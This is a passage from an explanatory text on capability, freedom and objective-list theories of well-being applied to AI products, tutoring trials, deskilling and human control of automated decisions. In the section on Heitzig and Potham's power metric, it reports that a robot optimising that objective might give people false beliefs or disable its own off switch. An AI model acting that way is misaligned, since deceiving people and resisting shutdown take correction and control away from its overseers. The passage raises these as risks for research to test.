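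A doctor who leaves a comfortable job to work in a refugee camp may lower her well-being while achieving a goal that matters more to her. She was just as free to live comfortably as before, since she could have stayed. An AI assistant that hid news of the camp to spare her distress might have kept her well-being high but reduced her agency.

### Ranking one capability set against another

Lena's set contains everything in Omar's and more, so it is easy to say who has more freedom. Usually, though, each of two sets contains something the other lacks. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu looked for a general rule in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990, online edition 2016), starting from three axioms:

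- All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them gives any choice.
- A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, never changes how they compare.

If the ranking is also transitive (a set that beats a second set also beats anything the second set beats), the only rule that satisfies these axioms ranks sets by their number of options. By the first axiom, {a} and {b} are equal. Adding c to both makes {a, c} equal to {b, c}, and repeating this step makes all pairs equal. The second axiom puts {a, b} above {a}. Adding c to both then puts {a, b, c} above {a, c}, so sets of three beat pairs, and the same reasoning extends to larger sets.

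In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) traces this result mainly to the first axiom. Foster weakens the other two, so that adding an option may leave freedom unchanged and removing an option that two sets share may change how they compare. The only rankings that satisfy the first axiom and the weakened two are those that count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it.

Sen rejects the first axiom. He says that if he wants to walk home, being allowed only to hop there on one leg does not give him as much freedom as being allowed only to walk. Pattanaik and Xu themselves found simple counting naive.

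Counting options is an especially poor way to measure freedom when AI makes new ones easy to create. A company could create a hundred chatbot companions with different names and voices in an afternoon, and each would add as much to the count as a friend. If a town lost its library, choir and football club but gained four more chatbots, its residents would appear to have more freedom. Counting only up to a limit doesn't help, because near-identical options can reach the limit as easily as different ones. It is also unclear whether two personalities for the same chatbot are two options or one option with two settings.

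Garnett (2016), in *Value neutrality and the ranking of opportunity sets*, argues that keeping an element of purely counting options is the best way to honour a liberal commitment to neutrality about values. Neutrality helps when officials might otherwise dismiss a minority's way of life as worthless. But if a hundredth chatbot counts as much as a first friend, whoever can produce the most options has a great deal of influence over the result.

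Other rules use information about the options. Suppose Nora could have either of two sets of options for her evenings. One has a friend and a companion chatbot, and the other has a hundred chatbots and no friend. On sociable evenings, she rates seeing the friend at 10 and any chatbot at 4. On solitary evenings, she rates the friend at 2, the chatbot in the first set at 7 and the best of the hundred at 8.

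| Rule | Friend and one chatbot | A hundred chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 2 | 100 |
| Best option on a solitary evening | 7 | 8 |
| Flexibility, if both moods are equally likely | 8.5 | 6 |
| Diversity | two kinds | one kind |

Economists usually value a set of options by its best option. This method adds no value for the near-identical chatbots, but it also adds none for any other option Nora doesn't choose, and it depends entirely on her present preferences.

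The economist David Kreps suggested in 1979 that people value flexibility because they don't yet know what they will want. Kenneth Arrow later turned this into a measure of freedom by giving each possible preference a probability and averaging the value of the best option under each. If Nora's options include the friend, the best one is worth 10 under one preference and 7 under the other, which average 8.5. If she has only chatbots, the values are 4 and 8, which average 6.

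Foster also describes a rule that needs no probabilities. Under this rule, one set offers more effective freedom than another if it is at least as good under every preference the person might have and better under at least one. The rule can't rank Nora's two sets, because which one is better depends on her mood. It can rank other sets, even when a person's possible preferences are exact opposites. In Foster's example, a film fan sometimes wants dancing without fights and sometimes wants fights without dancing. Choosing between the film with the most dancing and the film with the most fighting is better for her in both moods than choosing between two films in the middle.

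Valuing flexibility gives weight to options that a person may want later, but a product can change how likely she is to want them. If p is the chance that Nora feels sociable, the set with the friend is worth 7 + 3p and the set of chatbots is worth 8 − 4p, so the set with the friend is worth more only if p is above one in seven. If using chatbots left her feeling sociable less than one evening a week, the set of chatbots would seem to offer more freedom. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed using the preferences that any reasonable person might have in her position. This would keep the friend in the calculation, but someone would have to decide which preferences are reasonable.

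Measuring diversity has a similar difficulty. To most people, all the chatbots seem to be one kind of option, but their maker could argue that they differ in temperament, age and interests. Diversity also doesn't measure quality, since hopping home is different from walking but worse. Any rule that handles near-identical options sensibly needs a judgement about which options, or which differences between them, are important.

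### Nussbaum's list and Sen's refusal to write one

Martha Nussbaum makes that judgement openly, with a list of ten central capabilities:

- life, without dying early
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, including safety from assault
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions, including being able to love and grieve
- practical reason, or forming and questioning a plan for one's own life
- affiliation, or living with others and being treated as an equal
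- living in relation to other species
- play
- control over one's environment, both political and material

Martha Nussbaum holds that every person is entitled to a minimum level of each capability on her list. The items are general, so countries can define them in their own ways, and she treats the list as open to revision.

Martha Nussbaum argues for a fixed list of capabilities mainly because praising freedom in general doesn't settle which freedoms deserve protection. A factory owner's freedom to pollute a river conflicts with other people's health, and a government needs grounds for protecting their health. A fixed list also guards against adaptive preferences, since people who are used to going without clean water might leave it off their own list.

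Sen often writes about important capabilities such as being well nourished and avoiding early death, but he objects to theorists fixing one list for every purpose before the people concerned have discussed it. Relief workers in a famine and officials designing disability benefits need to look at different capabilities, and public discussion can change people's minds about what matters. Baujard and Gilardone (2015), in *Sen is not a capability theorist*, argue that the standard reading misunderstands Sen by having him simply replace utility with capability and keep the old method of adding up individual scores to get social welfare.

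AI exposes a weakness in each position. Nussbaum's list doesn't mention being able to reach a human official when a computer has refused your benefit claim. This might come under affiliation or control over one's environment, but readers could disagree about that. A public discussion could add it explicitly, along with other abilities whose loss nobody foresaw. However, people who form their opinions in conversation with AI products may leave out abilities they have learned from those products not to miss. A fixed list protects better against that influence.

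### When an AI system benefits someone

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use Sen's and Nussbaum's ideas to define when an AI system benefits a person. They add social conditions to Sen's formula, such as transport, libraries and norms about who may use them. They then assess each life open to a person by how far it secures basic capabilities (they use Nussbaum's ten), how well it serves her own considered goals, with a separate score for each goal, and how well it satisfies any other preferences she has.

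A system gives someone a weak benefit if it improves their options only as judged by their passing preferences. London and Heidari give the example of a smart speaker that saves someone from picking up a phone to play music. A meaningful benefit, which they call assistance, must improve the person's basic capabilities or their ability to pursue their considered goals. A system that helped an older person with early cognitive decline to plan meals, keep to a budget and cook could do both. A talking assistant would probably give Omar a meaningful benefit, while a 101st chatbot would give Nora at most a weak one.

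London and Heidari also set two conditions that any interaction must meet to be morally permissible. First, it must leave the person at least one way of living that is above the minimum for every basic capability. Second, for each of her best life plans, it must leave her a plan that is at least as good for every one of her goals. A plan is among her best if no other available plan is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one.

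Suppose a teacher has two such plans, one scoring 8 for career and 3 for family, and the other 4 and 7. Her employer introduces software that raises the first plan's career score to 10, but using it takes such long hours that the second plan becomes impossible. Her highest total rises from 11 to 13, yet the change fails the second condition because she no longer has a plan that gives her at least 4 for career and 7 for family. If the scores are kept separate, nobody has to decide how much career gain makes up for a loss in family life.

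But the condition is very strict. Machine translation violates it if one translator loses her career and has no alternative as good for all her goals, no matter how many other people gain from cheap translation. Taken literally, the condition would rule out much ordinary technological progress. London and Heidari leave open how to weigh one person's interests against another's, so the condition is more useful for identifying who has lost something than for deciding whether to allow a product.

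This part of the framework also treats a person's considered goals as fixed, so it can't settle the case of the woman who stopped caring about friends after a year with an AI companion. The minimum for affiliation gives her some protection because it doesn't depend on her goals, but she remains above that minimum as long as she can still see friends if she wants to. The model covers her abilities at the time she uses the product, so someone would have to assess her again years later to find out whether she had lost them.

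### Who decides which capabilities matter

Governments that follow the capability approach can provide options and let people choose among them. For example, they can make sure everyone has food without stopping anyone from fasting. This gives people more say than adding up their pleasant and unpleasant moments would, because an analyst has no reason to rate a person's welfare lower for choosing a hard life.

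Someone other than the people affected still decides which capabilities the government should secure, and how much of each. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* describes the approach as concerned with the lives people "have reason to value". That phrase lets an assessor judge that people value lives they have no good reason to value, or fail to value lives they should. Others may also choose a clinic or a playground for people who would rather have cash.

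Compulsory schooling makes a child attend, whether or not she wants to, so that she will have more choices as an adult. Nussbaum accepts that governments may require functionings of children, and London and Heidari limit their model to competent adults. The usual defence is that children can't yet judge what they would be giving up, which is a good argument that the paternalism is justified. Compulsory schooling can also override the parents' idea of a good life. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish families to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade, which protected the parents' way of life but left the children with fewer careers open to them. A school that makes pupils write essays without AI likewise restricts them now to preserve what they can do later.

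Adults are a harder case because they can choose to give up a capability. Suppose a woman lets an AI assistant handle her money, letters and appointments, and after ten years can no longer manage them herself. Officials who respect each of her choices must let her capability set shrink, because protecting it would mean making her keep practising.

London and Heidari illustrate justified paternalism with a man so absorbed in conversation that he boards the wrong train, and a friend who pulls him off it. The friend is justified because she knows where he wants to go, he is missing a relevant fact, she has no time to tell him, and the pull harms him less than the mistake would. Forcing the woman to practise would fail this test, because either she already knows that her skills are fading or there is plenty of time to tell her.

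The company has duties too. London and Heidari point out that when someone relies on a system for something essential, its faults can threaten her basic capabilities, so it could be reasonable to require the company to keep the system dependable. But if the woman understands the risk and still prefers to let her skills decline, anyone who makes her maintain them because practical reason is on a list of capabilities is overriding her choice for her own good.

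## Measuring capabilities and human control in practice

The woman who lets an AI assistant handle her money, letters and appointments may not know how much of that work she could still do herself. A survey of her daily life wouldn't show this either, because it would record only what she does, and her capability set also includes what she could have done instead. Statisticians work around this problem by asking people what they are able to do, treating achievements as a sign of ability, or counting what people lack. Researchers can test skills more directly by taking the AI away and seeing how people manage.

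### Asking people what they can do

Health economists developed ICECAP-A, a questionnaire for adults with one question each on stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. Each question has four possible answers. For attachment, they run from "I can have a lot of love, friendship and support" down to "I cannot have any". Because the answers describe what a person can have, someone who is happy without friends but could have them can still choose the top answer. Analysts convert the answers into an index from 0 (no capability on any question) to 1 (full capability on all five).

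Al-Janabi, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure*, gave the ICECAP-A questions to 418 British adults. About 60% gave the top answer for love and friendship, but only 18% did so for being able to achieve and progress. To check that the index reflected freedom, the researchers also asked people how often they could do the things they wanted to in life. The answers had a correlation of 0.54 with the index, 0.44 with a standard health questionnaire and 0.30 with a question about happiness. Only the difference between the index and the happiness question was statistically significant.

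This check has a weakness, because both sides of the comparison are self-reports. Someone who has learned to want little may truthfully say that she can do everything she wants, and score highly on both measures. People in deprived neighbourhoods did not report lower capabilities than others, although the researchers had expected them to. Al-Janabi and colleagues suggest that this is because neighbourhood statistics are a poor guide to individual circumstances, but adaptation to poor conditions could produce the same result.

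The scoring also reintroduces preferences. *Capability well-being in mothers and fathers of autistic children*, a study of parents in China, used weights based on the British public's preferences because no Chinese weights existed. Those preferences therefore determined how much a Chinese mother's independence counted relative to her friendships.

A longer questionnaire, OxCAP-MH, comes closer to the subject of control. Researchers designed its 16 items for people with mental illness, and they include being able to influence local decisions and to express personal views. Each item scores from 1 to 5 and, as *Comparison of capability and health-related quality of life instruments* explains, all count equally. The total can therefore be anything from 16 to 80, and the final score is

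100 × (total − 16) ÷ 64

so a total of 56 gives 62.5. Vergunst, Jenkinson and colleagues (2017), in *Psychometric validation of a multi-dimensional capability instrument for outcome measurement*, tested it on 172 people with psychosis. They found that answers were fairly stable from one week to the next, and calculated that a change of 9.2 points was large enough to be meaningful.

Because of that threshold, the total score can miss a large change in a single capability. A person who lost all her influence over local decisions, going from the best answer to the worst, would lose 6.25 points (4 ÷ 64), which is too few to count as a meaningful change. An analyst who wants to know about control should look at that item separately.

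### Achievements as a stand-in

The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes, avoids asking people anything about their options. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income, after converting each to a scale from 0 to 1:

- health = (life expectancy − 20) ÷ (85 − 20)
- education = the average of (expected years of schooling ÷ 18) and (mean years of schooling ÷ 15)
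- income = (ln income − ln 100) ÷ (ln 75,000 − ln 100)

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Expected years of schooling are the years a child starting school now is likely to receive, and mean years are the average that adults have completed. Income is national income per person in dollars, adjusted for local prices. Because the formula uses the logarithm of income, an extra dollar per person raises the score more in a poor country than in a rich one.

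If a country has a life expectancy of 72, expected schooling of 14.4 years, mean schooling of 9 years and an income of $14,330, it scores 0.80 for health, 0.70 for education and 0.75 for income. These scores multiply to 0.42, and the HDI is the cube root of that, or about 0.749. If the country's income doubled and nothing else changed, its HDI would rise to about 0.782.

Sen treats a long life as evidence of capability, but years in a classroom are weaker evidence. If pupils spent as long at school as before but learned less because chatbots did their homework, the HDI would stay the same. If AI also raised national income, the HDI would go up.

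UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) argues that headlines about what AI can do obscure the choices people have and can realise, and that development depends more on how people reshape their economies to use AI than on the technology itself. According to a catalogue summary, one chapter examines how AI can "enhance or subvert human agency", and another warns that people lose agency when they believe the hype. The Human Development Index has no term for agency. IISD's *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI's Potential to Reignite Development* notes that progress on the index had slowed to a 35-year low. A government could use AI-driven growth to reverse that slowdown while its citizens lost their say in how it governed them.

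### Counting what people lack

National averages also don't show which people are badly off in several ways at once. Sabina Alkire and James Foster devised a method for identifying them. An analyst picks indicators, such as clean water or schooling, and sets a minimum and a weight for each. For each person, she adds up the weights of the indicators that fall below the minimum, and counts the person as poor if the sum reaches a poverty cut-off.

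Suppose there are four people and four equally weighted indicators, and the cut-off is half.

| | Deprivations | Share of the four indicators | Poor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 0 | no |
| Bo | 1 | 0.25 | no |
| Cem | 2 | 0.50 | yes |
| Dita | 3 | 0.75 | yes |

Two of the four people are poor, so the headcount is 0.5. The average share of deprivations among the poor is (0.50 + 0.75) ÷ 2 = 0.625. The index is the product of these two figures, 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.3125. This equals 5/16, because Cem and Dita have five deprivations between them out of the 16 that four people could have.

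If Dita lost the last thing she had, the headcount would stay at 0.5 but the index would rise to 0.375. Bo's deprivation is not counted, so a government could remove it without improving the index. The index here depends heavily on the cut-off. A cut-off of a quarter would include Bo and raise the original index to 0.375, while one of three-quarters would leave only Dita and lower it to 0.1875.

A statistics office could use the same method for AI, with indicators such as being unable to do one's job without a particular system or being unable to reach a human official. This would identify people who had lost control in several parts of life. The indicators would have to measure what people are able to do. Someone who could reach an official but always uses the chatbot because she finds it quicker isn't deprived, just as Sen's fasting man, who could eat, isn't starving.

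### What people can do without the AI

An exam comes closer to observing a capability than a survey does, because everyone has to try. Exam scores can also differ greatly from scores on work done with AI. In *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, Tsipursky (2026) describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school maths students. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group during practice, but 17% lower on an exam without it. A second group, whose chatbot guided them instead of supplying answers, scored 127% higher than the control group during practice and no worse on the exam.

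Newer trials have used AI tutors in ordinary lessons for longer periods. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half of the 48 classrooms used the Gemini tutor in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, with students working in pairs. On tests that an outside organisation wrote and administered, classes with the tutor scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than those without it, enough to move the median student to the 60th percentile.

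Students who were already good at maths gained more. The effect grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation of earlier attainment, so the estimate implies a gain of about 0.45 for a student one standard deviation above average and 0.06 for a student equally far below. Google suspects that motivation, reading and digital skills, which are conversion factors in Sen's sense, limited the weaker students' gains.

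*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Students in some grades practised maths on Khan Academy, a learning website, with an AI tutor called Khanmigo beside each exercise. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for the website alone. Almost all the students tried the tutor, but the median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days. The trial therefore measures the effect of having access to a tutor more than the effect of learning from one.

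A trial at the University of Maryland seemed to find that an AI tutor harmed students' performance. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 students, to either have an AI tutor on their course sites or not. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, with less certainty.

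It is hard to believe that the tutor caused this drop. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students who had access ever used it, and about 40% of those had only one session. If the whole effect came through users, they would have had to lose nearly two standard deviations on average (0.29 ÷ 0.15), enough to take an average student almost to the bottom of the class. Course grades also include homework, so they do not cleanly measure what students could do unaided.

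The best recent evidence on unaided ability is more encouraging. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors build their own AI tools, including practice tutors and role-playing exercises. They measured learning with exams taken without AI, mostly supervised and on paper. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared classes and by 0.32 when they compared students, though the first estimate is compatible with anything from 0.02 to 0.51. Students' course ratings did not improve, so a university that judged the tools by satisfaction would have missed the benefit.

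Li and colleagues attribute their results to the instructors' freedom to design their own tools. Their trial had no group using a generic chatbot, so it can't show that such a group would have done worse. Restrictions don't always help, either. Fischer, Rau and Rilke found in *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort* that university students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor did better in a test than students who had to read on their own first.

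How people use AI may matter more than how much access they have to it. In a trial with 52 software developers, Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) found that AI help lowered their understanding, except when they used it for explanations and did the work themselves.

Even an exam doesn't isolate ability completely, because people can give up. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had AI help with 12 fraction problems later solved fewer problems alone than a control group and skipped more. They may have been able to solve some of the problems they skipped. A person who can solve a problem but no longer bothers to try has lost less than one who can't solve it, although both get the same test score.

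### Losing skills at work

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites an American survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The most direct evidence comes from a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

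The doctors may have become less watchful, but the study wasn't randomized. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection. It also notes that the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly, although a loss of skill should have reduced it. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a later prospective trial found that doctors neither gained nor lost skill. The evidence so far justifies further testing but does not establish that AI deskills doctors.

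AI can also extend what people do without teaching them new skills. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave management consultants ChatGPT for data science tasks outside their expertise. The consultants did better than a control group on all three tasks, but afterwards they were no better at answering technical questions without ChatGPT. The researchers compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is on.

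The consultants could do more than before as long as they kept ChatGPT, so a low unaided score does not by itself mean a smaller capability set. Suppose a worker used to score 60 on a task, and now scores 80 with AI but only 40 without it. If she has AI for a share p of the time, her average is 40 + 40p, which is higher than 60 only when p is above a half. Her unaided score matters more if she is a doctor or a pilot, because a single failure could be fatal. An assessor needs her aided and unaided scores, and some idea of how dependable her access is, to judge how her capabilities have changed.

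### Leaving an AI service, and having a say

Her access also depends on the company's terms, and she can bargain over them only if she can leave. Usage figures don't distinguish customers who choose to stay from those who can't leave. Zhao and colleagues paid Americans to give up AI assistants, and most managed without them for two weeks, but people whose jobs depended on AI may not have signed up.

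Researchers could ask people whether they are able to stop using AI, with questions in the style of ICECAP-A. For example, they could ask whether someone is able to do her job, manage her bank account or claim a benefit without it. They could check the answers by having volunteers try, and recording the time, money and data they lose.

Legal rights are another imperfect guide. European data protection law lets people ask for human intervention in some important decisions made entirely by computer. Whether they have the capability to get it depends on how many of those who ask reach an official with the authority to change the decision, and how long that takes.

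Influence over work and government is harder to test by experiment. Labour's share of national income roughly indicates how much an economy still needs its workers, and hence their bargaining power. But a state could support everyone from the profits of automated firms, keeping incomes high while people had no say in work or government. A closer measure would be how often objections change outcomes, such as how often staff objections alter the introduction of new software or appeals overturn automated decisions. A low rate of successful appeals is still ambiguous, because the decisions may have been right.

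### Measuring power in bits

Some AI researchers have tried to define human power mathematically. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed an early measure called empowerment. It is the most information an agent's actions can carry about what happens next, so it is high when different actions reliably lead to different results. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure based on goals instead. They intend it as an objective for AI systems, which would try to increase people's power without guessing what they want.

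The calculation starts with a list of goals a person might have, each defined as bringing about some state of the world. For each goal g, the AI system estimates V(g), the probability that she would achieve it if she wanted to. This allows for her limited knowledge, her habits and mistakes, and what other people and the AI itself are likely to do. Her power is then

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum covers all the goals and ζ is a number above 1 that rewards reliability. Heitzig and Potham use ζ = 2 in their experiment.

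| What she can achieve | Sum | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two goals, for certain | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit |
| Any of four goals, with a 50% chance | 4 × 0.25 = 1 | 0 bits |
| Any of eight goals, for certain | 8 | 3 bits |
| Any of eight goals, with a 90% chance | 8 × 0.81 = 6.48 | 2.7 bits |

When a person is certain to achieve any goal she chooses, this measure amounts to counting options, which Pattanaik and Xu found naive as a measure of freedom. Allowing for mistakes improves on counting. If each option serves a different goal, and a person is 20 times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one, her power is greatest with about 19 options, at 2.4 bits. With a hundred options, it falls to 1.5 bits because she picks wrongly so often.

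This would count against offering Nora a hundred chatbots, but only because she might get confused. If talking to each chatbot counted as a separate goal, a dozen chatbots could still outweigh a friend. Heitzig and Potham prefer their method to London and Heidari's partly because it doesn't require a list of basic capabilities, but whoever divides the world into goals has to make some of the same judgements.

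The measure adds up −1/X across everyone, where X is the person's sum from the table. Taking away someone's last choice between two goals lowers X from 2 to 1, which lowers the total by half a point. Another person who already has at least that much choice would gain less than half a point, however powerful she became, so her gain alone can't make up for the loss. The combined gains of two such people could, so the protection is weaker in larger groups.

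The measure has one clear advantage over preference satisfaction. The woman who stopped caring about friends after a year with an AI companion would still lose power if she became less able to make them, because having friends remains a goal she might have.

In a small simulation, a robot following this objective shared a grid with a simulated human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, though it did not know where the human wanted to go. But in theoretical analysis, Heitzig and Potham also found that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them achieve more, or disable its own off switch if it judged itself very useful to them. They call for independent attempts to break the approach and for tests with real people.

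The basic formula also counts power that a person has only because the AI is helping her. Someone who could do nothing for herself would score highly as long as her assistant was capable and obedient. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even reducing people's power, which would give it a reason to make them less dependent on it. An assessor could calculate a person's power both with and without the assistant and report both results.

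### When heavy use means lost control

People can gain or lose control as AI writes a larger share of code or helps to make more decisions. The amount people use AI is therefore a poor measure of disempowerment, even though companies already have the figures. A composer who writes everything at the piano still controls her music, although she could hardly write it by singing. Similarly, programmers who let AI write all their code may have more say than before over what their software does.

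People may have lost control of a system if they approve whatever it recommends. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because people should accept most of a good system's recommendations. A better test is to plant some plainly wrong recommendations and see whether people reject them. Suppose three benefit offices each use AI for all of their 5,000 cases, and an auditor plants 50 wrong recommendations in each office.

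| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases using AI | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recommendations accepted | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Planted errors that staff noticed | 45 | 4 | 45 |
| Planted errors that the office corrected | 44 | 4 | 6 |

The usage and approval figures are identical, but only Office A is in control of its decisions. Staff in Office B approve decisions without checking them. Staff in Office C notice the errors, but their managers don't act, perhaps because admitting a mistake would expose the office to legal claims. An auditor who checked only whether staff noticed errors would have wrongly concluded that Office C was in control.

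Planted errors also have limits, because auditors tend to plant the kinds of mistake they can think of, and staff who know about an audit may pay more attention than usual. Interviews can cover what the counts don't measure, such as whether officials understand the recommendations and feel free to reject them. The office could also switch the system off for a day to test whether staff can still decide cases themselves.

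## Objective lists: goods that count whether or not people want them

Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. An auditor who checks whether officials can still decide cases without AI assumes that this skill is worth keeping, and an objective list makes such assumptions explicit. Unlike Nussbaum's list of what people should be able to do and be, an objective list names what makes their lives go better once they have it.

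### What the lists contain

Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, separates theories of which things are good for people from theories of why they are good. The Ten Commandments, for example, list wrong acts, while divine command theory explains what makes an act wrong. An objective list names goods, whereas a desire theory explains that things are good because someone wants them, so we have to find out what people want before we can list what is good for them under that theory.

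Hedonism is then an objective list with one item. Fletcher imagines an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of angering his god. If the ascetic feels pleasure anyway, a hedonist must say that it was good for him, even though he did not want it. So researchers who measure welfare by adding up feelings already count something that people may not want, and they disagree with other list theorists about what else to count.

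The legal philosopher John Finnis gave a well-known list in 1980, James Griffin gave another in 1986, and Thomas Hurka gave a third in *Perfectionism* (1993).

| | Goods |
|---|---|
| Finnis | life and health, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness, religion |
| Griffin | accomplishment, autonomy and liberty with the basic means to use them, understanding, enjoyment, deep personal relations |
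| Hurka | physical excellence, knowledge, achievement |
| Fletcher | achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue |

These lists can judge the same AI product differently. A pupil whose chatbot does her homework learns less, and three of the lists count knowledge as a good in itself. On Fletcher's list, she loses only whatever achievement, self-respect or happiness the knowledge would have brought. An amusing evening with a companion chatbot counts as enjoyment for Griffin and pleasure for Fletcher, might count as play for Finnis, and is worth nothing in itself on Hurka's list. Fletcher also leaves open how much each good counts and whether a life can be good if it lacks some of them.

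Unlike the other lists, Hurka's comes from a theory, perfectionism, which holds that a good life develops human nature. For Hurka, human nature includes our bodies and our capacity to form and act on sophisticated beliefs and plans, which is why knowledge and achievement are on his list. The drawback is that pleasure has no obvious place on it, though most people think a life of constant pain is bad. Hurka did not present perfectionism as a theory of well-being, and a later book of his discusses pleasure, virtue and love alongside knowledge and achievement.

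### The grass counter and the deceived businessman

John Rawls imagined a man who earns his living by solving hard mathematical problems and whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. He gets what he wants, enjoys it and would presumably rate his life highly. List theorists say he still lacks a great deal, including friendship and meaningful achievement. Rawls accepted that counting grass was good for this man, so the example persuades only people who already find his life impoverished.

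Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who dies content, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when in fact they have deceived him for years. Measures of feeling and life satisfaction would rate his life as good, which seems wrong. But a desire theorist can explain what went wrong without an objective list, because the man wanted real love and did not get it.

A list becomes necessary when a person no longer wants the good she lacks. Suppose a woman believes that her AI companion loves her. If she wants real love and the companion feels nothing, her desire is unmet. If after a year she no longer cares whether it loves her, a desire theorist has no objection. Someone whose list includes friendship can still say that she lacks something good, provided that the companion does not count as a friend.

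### Why these goods and not others

Critics call the lists arbitrary because the lists differ on religion, play and virtue. One reply is that explanation has to stop somewhere, and that hedonists can't explain why pleasure is good either. This is fair, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether religion belongs on the list.

Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, offers a way to decide. Something belongs on the list if it passes all of five tests:

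- Most people want it most of the time.
- Most people who get it welcome it, even if they did not want it before.
- The satisfaction it gives lasts.
- People who have it without noticing can come to appreciate it.
- People miss it badly when they lose it.

Revenge does not count as a good because the satisfaction soon fades. Health counts, although healthy people rarely think about it. Reichlin holds that wanting something is evidence that it is good but does not make it good.

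But AI products can shape this evidence. Ruan and colleagues cite Muldoon and Parke, who suggest that heavily dependent users of a chatbot may experience an update to it as something like losing a loved one. Such users would supply evidence for the fifth test. The tests could add companion chatbots to the list if most people came to want them and found lasting satisfaction in them, and could remove friendship if most people stopped missing their friends. Reichlin also says that desirability rests on basic features of human nature. That would protect friendship, but the argument would then depend on what human nature is rather than on the five tests. A more practical safeguard would be to give extra weight to the responses of people who have lived both with and without a product.

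A second objection is that objective lists are elitist. This is a reasonable complaint about a list that requires great intellectual or artistic accomplishment, but not about one that contains friendship and pleasure, which almost anyone can have.

### Goods that leave a person cold

Peter Railton objected in 1986 that a person's good must be something he would find at least somewhat attractive if he were rational and well informed. He thought any other idea of a person's good would be "intolerably alienated". By an objective list, a man's life could be going splendidly even if his knowledge, his honours and his health bored him. This is called the resonance objection because it requires a good to resonate with the person it benefits.

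Fletcher replies that some goods already include the right attitudes. Nobody can have a friend without caring about him, so nobody can be entirely indifferent to a friendship they have. This reply suits Fletcher's list, which omits health and knowledge, two things a person can have without caring about them. Reichlin instead points to shy people who do not want friends until someone persuades them to try. Their initial indifference did not show that friendship would do them no good. That answers the objection for people who would come to value friendship, but not for those who try it and still dislike it.

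Defenders of hybrid theories accept the objection and hold that a listed good benefits someone only if she also enjoys or endorses it. Parfit suggested that the listed goods and pleasure may each be worth little alone, and that what is good for people is to have both together. On a hybrid theory, the bored man gains nothing from his knowledge. The grass counter enjoys what he does but gains little from it, because counting grass is not worth much.

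Under a hybrid theory, a company that manufactures a preference for something worthless adds nothing to people's welfare, however much they endorse it. But the theory doesn't give the same protection when people stop valuing a real good. Take again the woman who stopped caring about friends after a year with an AI companion, and suppose her friendships are worth 8 points on the list. A simple hybrid theory multiplies those 8 points by how much she endorses the friendships, on a scale from 0 to 1.

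| | Endorsement | Bare list | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the companion | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| A year later, friends still visit | 0.25 | 8 | 2 |
| She lets the friendships end | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

On the bare list, the change in her attitude doesn't lower her welfare, and the end of the friendships lowers it by 8. On the hybrid theory, the change in attitude lowers it by 6 and the end of the friendships by only 2. An analyst who compared her life before and after the companion would find the same total loss either way. But an official who arrived after her attitude had changed would find much less reason to protect the friendships on the hybrid theory, because three points of pleasure from the companion would be enough to outweigh them.

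Hybrid theorists could count only attitudes that a person formed without manipulation. They would then have to say which influences are legitimate, as Perrier had to when deciding which learning was "admissible".

### From a list to a survey

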